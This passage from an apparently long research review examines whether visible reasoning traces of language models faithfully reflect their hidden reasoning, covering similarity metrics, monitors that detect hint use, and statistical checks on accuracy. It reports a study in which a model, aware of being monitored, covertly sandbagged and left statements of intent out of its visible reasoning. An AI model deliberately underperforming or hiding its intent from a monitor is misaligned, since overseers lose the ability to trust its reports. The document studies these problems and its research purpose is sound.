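Better performance with a longer trace doesn't show that the trace is faithful either. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites experiments where replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit on some tasks. The extra tokens gave the model more room to compute, whatever the words were. Wang argues that reasoning happens mainly in the activations and that the text is only a partial view of it, but accepts that the text carries the reasoning when a task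 forces the model to use explicit intermediate steps.

Li, Yang and colleagues likewise found that written reasoning improved accuracy most in the settings where its timing least matched the model's internal commitment. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on ProsQA, so it may not generalize. Still, it is a reason to prefer tests like METR's, in which the model needs specific intermediate results, over simply comparing accuracy with and without a trace.

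### Useful to a monitor without being faithful

Many people who read traces want to know whether the model is cheating or whether someone has manipulated it, and they don't need a full account of its reasoning for that. A trace is monitorable for a behaviour if a person or program can use it to detect that behaviour, and an unfaithful trace can still be monitorable.

METR gave a language model a mathematics problem and another model's trace and answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the other model had used one. The judge caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught 99% even when the clue was so simple that the other model didn't need to write anything to understand it. A trace may show that a model used a clue even if it never mentions one, for instance if it reaches the right answer to a very hard problem with no real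 derivation.

An internal trace that fails the strict test of faithfulness can still be worth reading, and so can a close copy of it. But finding nothing suspicious in a trace is much weaker evidence than finding something suspicious. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

Li, Ma and colleagues use two case studies to argue that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence, and that success or failure on one reveals little about the other.

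In the first, DeepSeek-14B analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, and removed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random direction. This is modest evidence that the reasoning in the trace was connected to the computation behind the answer. (The p-value was 0.051.)

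They then asked a jury of three language models to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside text would make a program set aside too little memory. The jury accepted this claim, which is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Two people who graded the analyses from the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the jury's problem was probably its own competence, which a more exact or more faithful trace would not have fixed.

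The second case study had the opposite result. The researchers told DeepSeek-14B that an expert favoured a wrong answer. GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly identified whether the model had changed its answer in all 22 test cases. However, all seven attempts to locate a specific part of the model responsible for the change failed. The traces mentioned the expert 73% of the time, but the researchers could not establish that these mentions reflected how the expert's opinion had affected the answer.

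The monitor may not have needed the trace. A rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22 in these cases, because every changed answer was the one the expert had recommended. Li, Ma and colleagues say that, on this evidence, a university that wanted to use the model as a tutor could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but should not show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

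## Does low overlap show that the visible trace misrepresents the reasoning?

R12 can be low because the visible trace differs in content from the internal reasoning, or because it gives the same content in different words.

Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80, and the prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is 12. The internal trace is "the professor says 12 and I get 8 plus 4 is 12 so I agree", where 8 is 10% of 80 and 4 is 5%. Here are seven invented visible traces that could accompany it, each with a ROUGE-L F1 of exactly 0.5.

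| Change | Visible trace | Misleading? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Professor 12; 8 + 4; agree. | No | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Omission | 8 plus 4 is 12. | Yes | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Translation | Laut Professor 12, und 8 plus 4 ist 12. | No | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Invention | The professor says 12 and I checked three textbooks. | Yes | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Paraphrase | The professor claims 12 and adding 8 to 4 gives me 12 too. | No | 0.538 | 0.467 |
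| Reordering | 12, says the professor, and 12 is 4 plus 8, so I agree. | No | 0.538 | 0.467 |
| Different method | The professor says 12 and 80 times 3 over 20 is also 12. | Yes | 0.538 | 0.467 |

The omission hides that the model had been given the answer. The invented step is a check that never took place, and the last trace shows a calculation that the model didn't do. Each misleading trace has the same precision and recall as a harmless one, so these metrics can't distinguish them. A change of notation has the same effect as the translation, since a trace written in formulas shares few words with one written in prose.

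It isn't always clear whether a difference between the two traces is harmless. In the traces that Luo and colleagues elicited, GPT-6 Astra wrote one line for a piece of algebra that took Claude Opus 4.8 about five. If a model with an equally terse internal trace filled in the missing lines for the user, the overlap would be low. The added lines would be a helpful explanation if the model had done those steps without writing them down, but an invention if it hadn't, and comparing the two texts couldn't show which.

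Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful is also open to dispute. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a hint test flagged traces as unfaithful, but other metrics classified many of them as faithful, more than half in some models. The paper is about how a trace relates to the model's computation, but a visible trace can also leave out parts of an internal trace without misrepresenting it. Whether the omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. A reader who wants to learn percentages doesn't need the part about the professor, but it matters to someone testing whether the model can work out percentages unaided.

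### Measures that compare meaning

Lu and colleagues scored one set of Qwen3-14B traces with ROUGE-L and five other measures, all of which try to look past the wording.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "says" and "claims" would nearly match in the example. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities in both directions. Common versions accept only about 500 tokens, so longer traces have to be split or scored with a different model.

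AlignScore uses a model trained to estimate whether a passage supports a sentence. It splits one text into passages and the other into sentences, scores each sentence against every passage, and averages the sentences' highest scores. Lu and colleagues used a symmetric version, which checks each text against the other.

MENLI builds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It is designed to detect small but important changes, such as a different number or an added "not", which barely affect a ROUGE-L score.

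Step F1 compares reasoning steps instead of words. A language model, here GPT-5 mini, splits both traces into single steps and pairs the steps that mean the same thing. The score combines the share of visible steps that were paired and the share of internal steps that were paired.

In G-Eval, a language model receives grading instructions and both texts, then gives a score, usually from 1 to 5. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for this as well.

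When a measure tests whether one text supports another, the result can depend on the direction of the test. The internal trace in the example supports everything in both the compression and the omission, so both would pass a test of whether the internal trace supports the visible one. The reverse test should catch the omission, because "8 plus 4 is 12" doesn't support any claim about a professor. The visible trace that uses a different method is harder to catch. Since 80 times 3 over 20 is 12, a model that judges whether one text follows from another may accept it, as it may accept any correct solution to a mathematics problem.

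Step F1 should detect the different method, but it gives every step equal weight. If an internal trace has 50 steps and the visible trace omits only the one about the professor, step F1 is still 0.99.

### How the measures scored the same traces

The table compares the control prompt, a plain request for the model to repeat its reasoning, with the example-based prompt ("elicited"). The r0–r2 columns use an internal trace from a separate, ordinary run, and the r1–r2 columns use the internal trace from the same run as the visible trace.

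| Measure | Control, r0–r2 | Control, r1–r2 | Elicited, r0–r2 | Elicited, r1–r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.263 | 0.154 | 0.385 | 0.730 |
| BERTScore | 0.649 | 0.423 | 0.697 | 0.849 |
| AlignScore | 0.534 | 0.322 | 0.621 | 0.816 |
| MENLI | 0.812 | 0.599 | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| Step F1 | 0.907 | 0.654 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| G-Eval | 3.38 | 2.61 | 3.63 | 3.83 |

Under the control prompt, R02 was only 0.263, within the range for real texts with no copying. But step F1 for the same pairs was 0.907, so the visible text contained most of the steps in an ordinary internal trace. This result is the most direct evidence that low overlap need not mean different reasoning. From the ROUGE-L score alone, a researcher might have concluded that the visible solution had little to do with how the model normally solves the problem.

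With a step F1 of 0.907, the visible text would be missing about 17% of the internal steps if every visible step matched an internal one. The score would be the same whether the missing steps were all repeated checks of the arithmetic or included the one where the model takes the professor's word for it.

The elicited traces improved much more on ROUGE-L than on step F1. R02 rose by 46%, from 0.263 to 0.385, while step F1 rose by 4%, from 0.907 to 0.942. The prompt seems to have changed how the model presented its solution more than which steps the solution contained.

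### When every good solution scores high

Measures that allow for rewording can also give high scores to solutions produced independently. Two people who separately work out 15% of 80 by adding 8 and 4 will have nearly the same steps. If any competent solution scores near the maximum, a high score can't show whose reasoning a text reports.

In the control, the visible text was closer on all six measures to the internal trace from a separate run than to the trace from its own run. Step F1 was 0.907 for the separate run and 0.654 for its own. Lu and colleagues don't explain this gap. A reader who saw only the 0.907 might think the model had reported its reasoning almost completely, when that score came from comparing the visible text with a different run's trace.

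The elicited traces were closer to their own run on every measure, by 0.345 for ROUGE-L, 0.195 for AlignScore, 0.152 for BERTScore, 0.038 for step F1 and 0.027 for MENLI. ROUGE-L, a crude word-matching score, separated the two runs best because wording varies more between runs than the solution does.

Step F1 had little room to rise. Its score for the separate run was only 0.058 below a perfect match, and the elicited traces covered 66% of that distance for their own run. On ROUGE-L, they covered 56% of a much larger distance. But small grading errors matter a great deal in such a narrow range. If GPT-5 mini's pairing mistakes shifted the step F1 score by 0.02, that would be about a third of the range. Lu and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied.

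In the separate test of matching exposed traces to their own runs, step F1 barely distinguished between runs even though its scores were well below the maximum, so the ceiling isn't the only difficulty.

Lu and colleagues did not score a correct solution from a different model or a textbook against the same internal traces, which would have been a useful control. If such a solution also got a step F1 of about 0.9, the 0.907 would show only that the visible solution was competent.

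ROUGE-L and step F1 are therefore more informative together. A low ROUGE-L with a high step F1 suggests that the visible trace retells the internal reasoning or solves the problem afresh along the same lines. If both are low, the visible trace probably has different content, and someone should read the two texts. A high ROUGE-L with a low step F1 should be rare, and might mean that the model copied the reasoning almost exactly but changed a few important words, such as a number or a "not".

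Meaning-based measures are not interchangeable. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared methods of writing summaries and found that those with higher BERTScores tended to have lower AlignScores, with a correlation of −0.685. The study used BERTScore to measure quality and AlignScore to measure whether a summary was true to its source, so a method could score high on one and low on the other without either measure being wrong. But a researcher who reported only BERTScore would rank the methods very differently from one who reported only AlignScore.

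### Language models as graders

Step F1 and G-Eval both depend on a language model's judgement, which may not match a person's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three language models then graded its visible reasoning.

The models graded consistently but agreed only weakly with the students on how thoroughly GPT-5.4 covered each step of the legal test. Both groups' average grades did rank the three prompts in the same order. The students' averages were 4.45, 4.22 and 3.95 out of 5, and the models' were 4.13, 4.00 and 3.61. The researchers concluded that such graders are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. In trace comparisons, then, a stable score from a language model isn't necessarily correct.

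Even for the simpler question of whether a trace acknowledges a hint, the answer depends on the grader. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared a keyword search, a search combined with a language model, and a separate language model acting as judge. A step F1 score could also change if a different model split the traces into steps.

### Aligning traces step by step

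*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether a model gives comparable explanations in different languages. Its method scores content and order separately, without using a language model as a grader. The study compared only visible traces, but the method could also compare a visible trace with an internal one.

The method first splits each trace into steps and each step into sentences. A language model turns every sentence into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists measures how close the sentences are in meaning. Raw similarities are hard to read, because even unrelated sentences can score well above zero. Sun and colleagues therefore set a floor, the average similarity of sentences from traces on different questions, and a ceiling based on sentences and their own translations. They rescale each similarity like this:

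calibrated similarity = (raw similarity − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. If the floor were 0.2 and the ceiling 0.9, a raw similarity of 0.55 would become 0.5.

The method then finds the best match for each sentence and each step in both directions, which gives a content score from 0 to 1. Several short steps can match one long step, so a difference in detail lowers the score less than it would under one-to-one matching. The order score runs from −1 to 1. It is the share of step pairs whose matches come in the same order minus the share whose matches come in the opposite order. If one trace has steps A, B and C and the other has A, C and B, two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so a simple version of the score is 0.33.

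Sun and colleagues tested six models in seven languages. For the main results, they kept only pairs of traces with correct answers. They also calculated a whole-text similarity, which treats each response as a single unit.

| Score | Range of averages |
|---|---|
| Whole-text similarity | 0.770–0.857 |
| Content, step by step | 0.502–0.629 |
| Order of steps | 0.307–0.470 |

These levels aren't directly comparable. The order score in particular spreads each match over several similar steps, so even two identical traces would usually score below 1. The rankings are more informative, and they show that whole-text similarity was a poor guide to whether two traces contained the same steps. Between 52.1% and 67.3% of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity were not in the top quarter for content, compared with 75% if the two scores were unrelated.

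Human judgements agreed more with the step-by-step scores than with whole-text similarity. Bilingual annotators rated 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs for equivalent reasoning without seeing the scores. Their ratings correlated with the content score at 0.37 for the Chinese pairs and 0.44 for the Spanish pairs, and with whole-text similarity at −0.07 and 0.03. Ratings from a language model given the same instructions matched the human ratings less closely than the content score did, and the model never used the label "substantially different". All 120 pairs came from Claude Opus 4.6, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so these results support the step-by-step scores but don't fully validate them.

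The content score was 0.090 higher on average when Sun and colleagues compared English traces for a question and its English paraphrase than when they compared traces for the same question in different languages. Some of the difference may come from the measure, but they estimate that calibration favoured the English pairs by at most 0.024. The models' explanations therefore seem to differ somewhat between languages, so translation alone may not account for a low score between an internal trace in one language and a visible trace in another.

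Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as "divergence, not failure", and their results support that reading. Pairs of traces that shared a wrong answer had lower content scores than pairs that shared the right one, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty. Low scores were still useful for deciding which pairs to read first, because the quarter of pairs with the lowest content scores contained 44.0% of the shared errors, while a random quarter would contain 25%.

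Two changes would make the method more suitable for r1 and r2. It splits text at step headings, which internal traces often lack, so it would usually have to split at paragraph breaks instead. The floor would also need to come from different solutions to the same question, because a floor based on other questions removes only the resemblance between any two mathematical texts, not the further resemblance between any two good solutions to one problem.

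### Structure and style

According to *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an internal trace typically contains a first answer, self-corrections and alternative approaches, while the visible response is a more orderly solution. This tidying lowers ROUGE-L even if every remaining sentence is accurate.

How much leaving out checks lowers the score depends on the model. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, evaluation, which includes checking, made up 9.3% to 25.6% of the internal steps across seven models. If the models dropped only these steps and copied the rest word for word, and all steps were equally long, ROUGE-L could reach 0.95 for the model that evaluated least and 0.85 for the one that evaluated most. Most of the published R12 values are far below both, so missing checks can't be the whole explanation. In most of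 the models, evaluation also became more common towards the end of the internal trace, so a visible trace that stops at the first correct answer would lose much of it.

Luo and colleagues directly compared the structure of internal and exposed traces in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. A language model sorted each passage into one of seven main activities: reading the problem, analysing, planning, carrying out a step, exploring, verifying or monitoring progress. The mix was broadly similar in both kinds of trace, though the shares of individual activities differed. The researchers take this as a sign that the resemblance goes beyond vocabulary.

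A matching profile is weak evidence that an exposed trace reports a particular model's reasoning, however, because profiles were also broadly similar across four closed models from two companies. A match therefore can't show that two traces came from the same model.

The shape of the reasoning varied more. Luo and colleagues also turned the closed models' exposed traces for mathematics problems into trees, in which a new attempt or a return to an earlier stage adds a branch. The median tree had 27 passages for GPT-6 Astra, 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 136 for Claude Sonnet 5. The depth (how far the solution progressed) was about the same for all four, at 11 to 13 stages.

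Comparing the trees of r1 and r2 could show how the model tidied its reasoning. If the visible tree is as deep as the internal one but much narrower, the model probably kept the successful route and left out the failed attempts. That is fine for a student who wants the solution, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how close the model came to a different answer.

Style can be even more distinctive. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (ICML 2026) compared six models' reasoning in the thinking channel with reasoning elicited in their visible output. The two differed in recurring features: planning how to word the reply, self-talk, checking, backtracking, and signposting the structure. For some models, one or two of these features were often enough to identify a trace's channel with over 90% accuracy.

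That result shows that those models' visible traces aren't usually verbatim copies of their internal reasoning, because nobody could distinguish exact copies with better than 50% accuracy. It doesn't show that the visible reasoning was wrong, since removing every "hmm" and "wait" from a trace would make it easy to tell from the original without changing the mathematics.

Other results in the paper are more worrying. The gap grew on harder datasets and when the reasoning changed the final answer, which is when users have most reason to read the reasoning. The researchers also tested sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. When Claude Sonnet 4 knew it was being monitored, it sandbagged covertly in 47% of cases when it reasoned in the visible output, compared with 8% when it reasoned in the thinking channel. The rate was higher in the visible output mainly because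 the reasoning there left out explicit statements of intent.

A difference in style can be harmless, or it can accompany the omission that matters most. Deleting a one-sentence statement of intent would hardly lower ROUGE-L, so a researcher who finds a low score should look for specific missing content, such as a hint or a stated intention, before attributing the score to style alone.

### Reasoning summaries

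Reasoning summaries are the low-overlap text that users see most often. Their length limit alone keeps ROUGE-L low, and rewording lowers it further, so even an excellent summary would score poorly.

Sometimes there is no summary to score. In Raina and colleagues' legal study, GPT-5.4 often returned an empty one, although OpenAI billed for the hidden reasoning:

| Prompt | Average billed reasoning tokens | Empty summaries |
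|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1,709 | 50% |
| An expert's step-by-step method | 2,016 | 20% |
| A method the model drew from the court's official guide | 3,550 | 7% |

An empty summary has a ROUGE-L of 0, but it can't misrepresent anything. Averaging these zeros with the other scores could produce a false result. If every non-empty summary scored 0.2, the averages for the three prompts would be 0.10, 0.16 and 0.19. The longer instructions would seem to have made the summaries more accurate, when only the number of empty ones had changed. Researchers should report the share of empty summaries separately. Raina and colleagues did not grade the summaries, because even the non-empty ones were at most a compressed and possibly unfaithful version of the reasoning.

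When a summary does appear, it can mislead in ways that most of these measures would miss. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared summaries with the underlying reasoning and found a considerable number that were unfaithful. One omitted that the model had stated the correct answer before trying to solve the problem.

Suppose an internal trace reads "I remember the answer is 12. Now I need a reason. 8 plus 4 is 12." The summary reads "The model added 8 and 4 and got 12, which matched the answer it remembered." The internal trace supports nearly every part of the summary, so AlignScore and MENLI would probably rate it highly. Step F1 would pair most of the steps regardless of their order. But the model remembered the answer and then looked for a reason, while the summary implies that it calculated the answer and then found that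 it matched its memory. The reordering in the seven examples at the start was harmless because it didn't change how the professor's answer related to the sum. Here, the reordering hides the fact that the model started from the remembered answer.

A summary therefore needs a different test from an exposed trace. The first check is whether the internal trace supports each sentence in the summary, which avoids penalizing the summary for being short. A separate order score like Sun and colleagues' could flag a summary that puts the calculation before the answer when the internal trace has the answer first. Dropped hedges need their own check, because "probably 12" and "12" differ by one word, which would hardly change a score averaged over a whole summary. Only someone with the internal trace can run these tests, which for closed models usually means the provider.

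## Did the elicitation change how the model does the task?

As the 18 × 5 example showed, R12 can be perfect even if the eliciting prompt made the model use a different method.

The prompt can affect the result at two points, and a check on behaviour preservation has to cover both. The model reads the prompt before it writes r1, so the prompt may change the internal reasoning. The model then writes r2 before its final answer, so a mistake in the visible text can change the answer even if the prompt did not change r1.

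### Thinking aloud in psychology

Psychologists face the same question when they ask volunteers to talk while solving a problem, because the recording is of limited use if talking changes how the volunteers solve it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that the effect depends on the instructions. People can say what is already in their short-term memory without changing the course of their thinking, although it may slow them down. If the researcher asks for reasons, people have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they think.

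Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may keep track of the intermediate result 315 and can report it, but someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so they have no steps to report.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the proposal in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. They compared people who did a task silently with people who reported their thoughts while doing it. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. All kinds of reporting tended to make people slower.

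Thinking aloud can have large effects in opposite directions on different tasks, even when its average effect is near zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when they chose between two gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It had no significant effect on anagrams or visual puzzles, or across the four tasks combined. Ericsson and Simon's theory allowed for the drop in addition, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory, but not for the gain on the gambles. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a later review, also notes that the effect may depend on the task. For example, talking has impaired people's ability to solve insight problems without affecting their performance on other problems.

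Psychologists call this kind of interference reactivity. Russo and colleagues put it ahead of accuracy, since there is little point in checking whether a report is accurate if making it has already changed the process. They concluded that researchers should test for reactivity each time instead of relying on theory.

A model that writes r1 and then r2 completes its internal trace before it starts r2, so writing r2 can't disturb that trace. This makes the model more like a person who knows in advance what the experimenter will ask than a person who talks while thinking. Ericsson and Simon warned that people who know this may change how they normally work so that they can supply the information. We can't predict the size of this effect in a language model from the human results, but they are a good reason to measure it separately on each kind of task.

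### Did the internal trace change?

Lu and colleagues checked the internal trace with R01, which compares r0 with r1. In their comparison of 24 example-based prompts on Qwen3-14B, R01 was 0.379 under the control prompt, which simply asked the model to repeat its reasoning, and 0.263 under the prompt with the best R12. This looks like a considerable change in the internal reasoning, but the same comparison appears in two other places with different results:

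| Where it appears | R01, control | R01, best example-based prompt | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the 24 prompts | 0.379 | 0.263 | 0.116 |
| Table of untruncated traces | 0.397 | 0.337 | 0.060 |
| Comparison of ROUGE-L with scores based on meaning | 0.381 | 0.373 | 0.008 |

Parse failures probably account for about half of the fall in the first row, because dividing each R01 by its parse rate gives 0.395 for the control and 0.336 for the best prompt, almost exactly the values in the second row. The third row shows hardly any fall, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why it differs from the second.

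In that third test, they also compared r0 and r1 with measures that allow for rewording:

| Measure (r0–r1) | Control | Best example-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.381 | 0.373 |
| BERTScore | 0.533 | 0.704 |
| AlignScore | 0.500 | 0.665 |
| MENLI | 0.577 | 0.810 |
| Step F1 | 0.666 | 0.967 |
| G-Eval | 2.64 | 3.65 |

On every measure except ROUGE-L, the internal trace stayed closer to the ordinary trace with the eliciting prompt than with the control. The control is also a modified prompt rather than a sample of undisturbed behaviour, and it seems to have disturbed the model more than the eliciting prompt did.

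The control's visible text resembled an ordinary internal trace (r0) more than the control's own internal trace (r1) did, with step F1 scores of 0.907 and 0.666. When asked to repeat its reasoning in the reply, Qwen3-14B may have moved some of that reasoning there from the hidden channel. If every step in r1 matched a step in r0, a step F1 of 0.666 would mean that r1 contained only half of the ordinary steps. Missing or shortened internal traces in some runs could also have lowered the score. In either case, the distance between the eliciting prompt and the control doesn't measure how far the eliciting prompt moved the model from its ordinary behaviour.

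R01 also needs a run-to-run baseline, which Lu and colleagues' tables don't include. If two ordinary Qwen3-14B traces typically scored 0.34 against each other, an R01 of 0.337 would not indicate a change. If they scored 0.60, both prompts would have changed the wording of the internal trace a great deal.

### What does answer match count?

The other check is answer match, which was 38.6% under the control and 33.8% under the best prompt. This probably means agreement with the correct answer, though it could mean agreement with the model's ordinary answer. Lu and colleagues interpret a steady rate across prompts as evidence about whether the model "still solves the task", which fits the first reading better. Under the second reading, Qwen3-14B would have changed its answer to more than 60% of the questions merely because someone asked it to repeat its reasoning.

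If so, answer match measures accuracy, which is only indirect evidence that the model's behaviour was preserved. A model could get the same number of questions right under both prompts, but not all the same ones. The comparison of the 24 prompts also has no row for the ordinary run, so it doesn't show how many questions Qwen3-14B gets right when nobody asks for its reasoning.

Every answer match rate in the tables for the open-weight models is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, as it would be if the denominator were always 500. If the denominator were only the 391 parsed responses, about half of the rates would have an odd last digit. So the denominator includes the responses that didn't parse.

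The responses that failed to parse probably don't all count as wrong, though. Under one prompt, only 259 responses parsed, but 173 answers (34.6%) matched. If every parsing failure counted as a mismatch, all 173 matches would have to come from those 259 responses. That would be a match rate of 67%, compared with at most 40% under the control. More likely, the program could find a final answer even when it couldn't separate the visible reasoning from it. R01 and answer match would then cover different sets of responses.

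Lu and colleagues ran the same elicitation on five other models, where the two checks point in nearly opposite directions:

| Model | R01 | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.421 | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.370 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.337 | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.328 | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.248 | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.208 | 38.4% |

Gemma-4-31B has the highest R01 (0.421) and R02 (0.355), so both its internal and its visible text stayed relatively close to its ordinary reasoning. But it has by far the lowest answer match. The prompt may have made Gemma worse at the task, or Gemma may have written correct answers in a form the program didn't recognise. Scoring an ordinary run with the same program would show which happened. R01 also depends on how much a model's wording varies from run to run, so Gemma's higher score doesn't necessarily mean the prompt affected it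 less than it affected Qwen3.6-27B.

### Is a fall of 4.8 points a real loss?

If both of Qwen3-14B's rates come from 500 questions, the model answered 193 correctly in the control condition and 169 with the best example-based prompt, a difference of −4.8 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a standard error of 3.04 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −10.7 to +1.1. Because that interval includes both a loss of ten points and a slight gain, these figures alone don't show whether accuracy fell.

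But the two prompts used the same questions, so a paired analysis would be more precise. McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result differed between the prompts. If b is the number of questions the model got right only under the control prompt, and c the number it got right only under the eliciting prompt, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

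Here b − c must be 24, but the sum b + c could take many values. These three invented patterns all fit the published rates:

| Questions that switched | Right only under the control | Right only under the eliciting prompt | McNemar statistic | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 14.40 | −7.2 to −2.4 |
| 100 | 62 | 38 | 5.76 | −8.7 to −0.9 |
| 200 | 112 | 88 | 2.88 | −10.3 to +0.7 |

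The loss is significant if fewer than 150 questions switched. Anyone with the per-question answers could count how many switched in a few minutes.

The results from all 24 prompts are stronger evidence of a loss than the single comparison. Every prompt had a lower answer match than the control, ranging from 29.4% to 34.6% and averaging 32.9%. At that average, a run of 500 questions would typically vary by about 2 points by chance, so the control's 5.7-point lead is unlikely to be luck. However, the loss is only relative to the control prompt, and some of it may come from answers that the program couldn't find.

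A researcher who wants to show that a prompt preserved accuracy needs an equivalence test. A non-significant McNemar result only means that the study didn't detect a difference, which can easily happen with a small sample. For an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. If the data rule out both a loss and a gain at least that large, the researcher can conclude that the accuracies are equivalent within the margin.

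The test passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For Qwen3-14B, the unpaired 90% interval runs from −9.8 to +0.2 points, so it would fail with a margin of 2 or 5 points and pass with 10. Because the outcome depends on the margin, the researcher has to choose it before seeing the results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

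Singh also gives a formula for the number of questions that a paired equivalence test needs. If d is the share of questions that switch between right and wrong, and m is the margin as a proportion, then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The two constants give a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of confirming it if the true difference is zero. If the true difference is small but not zero, the test needs more questions.

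| Share of questions that switch | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 1,546 | 6,183 |
| 20% | 495 | 3,092 | 12,366 |
| 30% | 742 | 4,637 | 18,548 |

If a fifth of the answers switched, Lu and colleagues' 500 questions would therefore be about enough for a margin of 5 points but far too few for a margin of 2 points.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

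Even a successful equivalence test on accuracy leaves room for many changed answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) has an unusually clear case. Qwen-3.5-4B answered 90 questions about legal documents under two versions of the request and got 68 right both times:

| | Right with version B | Wrong with version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with version A** | 64 | 4 |
| **Wrong with version A** | 4 | 18 |

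The accuracies are identical because four new mistakes cancelled out four corrections. The model's answer to one of the 18 questions in the bottom right cell also changed, from one wrong answer to another, so nine answers changed in all. Both corrections and new mistakes occurred in 22 of the study's 30 comparisons.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that switch between right and wrong. The paper studied quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

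The two kinds of flip cancel surprisingly closely, given that a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap in probability between the model's top option and the next best. The gap tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In one test with Llama2-70b, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Enough of the changed wrong answers became right to offset the right answers that became wrong.

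Singh found the same cancellation in a much larger set of 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

Even a prompt change that doesn't ask for reasoning can have this effect. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Between two plausible dates, a median of 6.6% of items switched between right and wrong, while accuracy moved by a median of 2.3 points. An eliciting prompt with long worked examples changes the input much more than a different date does.

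Some of the switching would happen with no change at all, because a model's answers vary between runs. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, subtracts this part:

excess churn = disagreement between conditions − disagreement between repeats of one condition

Suppose two ordinary runs disagree on 12% of questions, and an ordinary run and an elicited run disagree on 18%. Only the 6-point difference, the excess churn, is evidence that the prompt changed the answers. Ning measured excess churn in a question-answering system whose document collection had grown. It was 6.44 points when answers were compared by wording and 10.25 points when they were compared by meaning, while accuracy fell by only 1.50 points.

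Subtracting the noise can also make an apparent change disappear. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) retrained models to judge their own abilities, then checked whether they could still solve the same problems. The results changed for 4.5% of queries on average, but sampling alone was expected to change 5.4%. Without the second figure, the researchers might have concluded that the training had altered the models' abilities.

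### Accuracy with the hidden channel switched off

Luo and colleagues used accuracy to check whether the reasoning they elicited did the same job as a model's own hidden reasoning. These are the average accuracies of their two open-weight models on the 80 competition problems:

| Model | No reasoning | Elicited visible reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.5% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
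| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 84.3% | 89.9% |

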